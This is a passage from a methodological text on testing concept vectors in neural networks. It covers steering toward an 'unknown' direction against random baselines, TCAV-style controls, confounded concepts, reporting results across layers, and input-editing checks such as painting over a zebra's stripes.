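The effect of steering should first be compared with that of random directions of the same strength, because pushing a model in any direction can change what it does. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards a vector for "unknown" while asking them factual questions. Where a model had given a wrong answer that it rarely repeated, the vector raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points, well above the 1 to 9 points for a random vector with the same side effect. Where a model had given a wrong answer but sometimes gave the right one, steering corrected 3 to 11% of the wrong answers. A random vector corrected 6 to 9%, so these corrections don't show that the "unknown" vector helped the models recall facts.

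Random directions are a weak baseline for testing whether a network uses a concept direction, because most of them have little capacity to change the output. A vector computed from real activations may have a larger effect than they do, whatever it represents. A stricter comparison uses vectors trained on randomly chosen examples, as in TCAV's significance test, or on unrelated concepts.

The analyst should also train vectors for concepts that often occur with the one being tested, and compare them. If "red" and "triangle" have similar vectors, a high score for one could be due to the other. Adding examples that contain only one of the two, such as blue triangles and red squares, can separate them. Pairs of pictures that differ only in the concept are better still, because the difference of means then reflects only that concept. Comparing the activation differences from each pair also shows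 whether the concept shifts activations in about the same direction every time.

Testing several layers and reporting all of them guards against choosing the one with the most convenient score. If layers with similar accuracy on new pictures disagree about the sign, the scores don't support a conclusion in either direction. Agreement across layers is weaker evidence than it looks, since the melanoma scores agreed even though the vectors probably didn't represent their concepts.

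The most direct check is to change both the activation and the input. Adding the vector to the activation and running the rest of the network shows whether the derivative's prediction holds for a step of realistic size. But it can't show that the vector represents stripes, or that any picture would move the activation that way. Testing that requires painting over a zebra's stripes, leaving the rest of the picture alone, and measuring the logit again. If the logit falls but subtracting the vector has no effect, the vector represents stripes poorly. If subtracting the vector lowers the logit but painting over the stripes doesn't, the network responds to that direction, but there is no evidence that it relied on the stripes in this picture.
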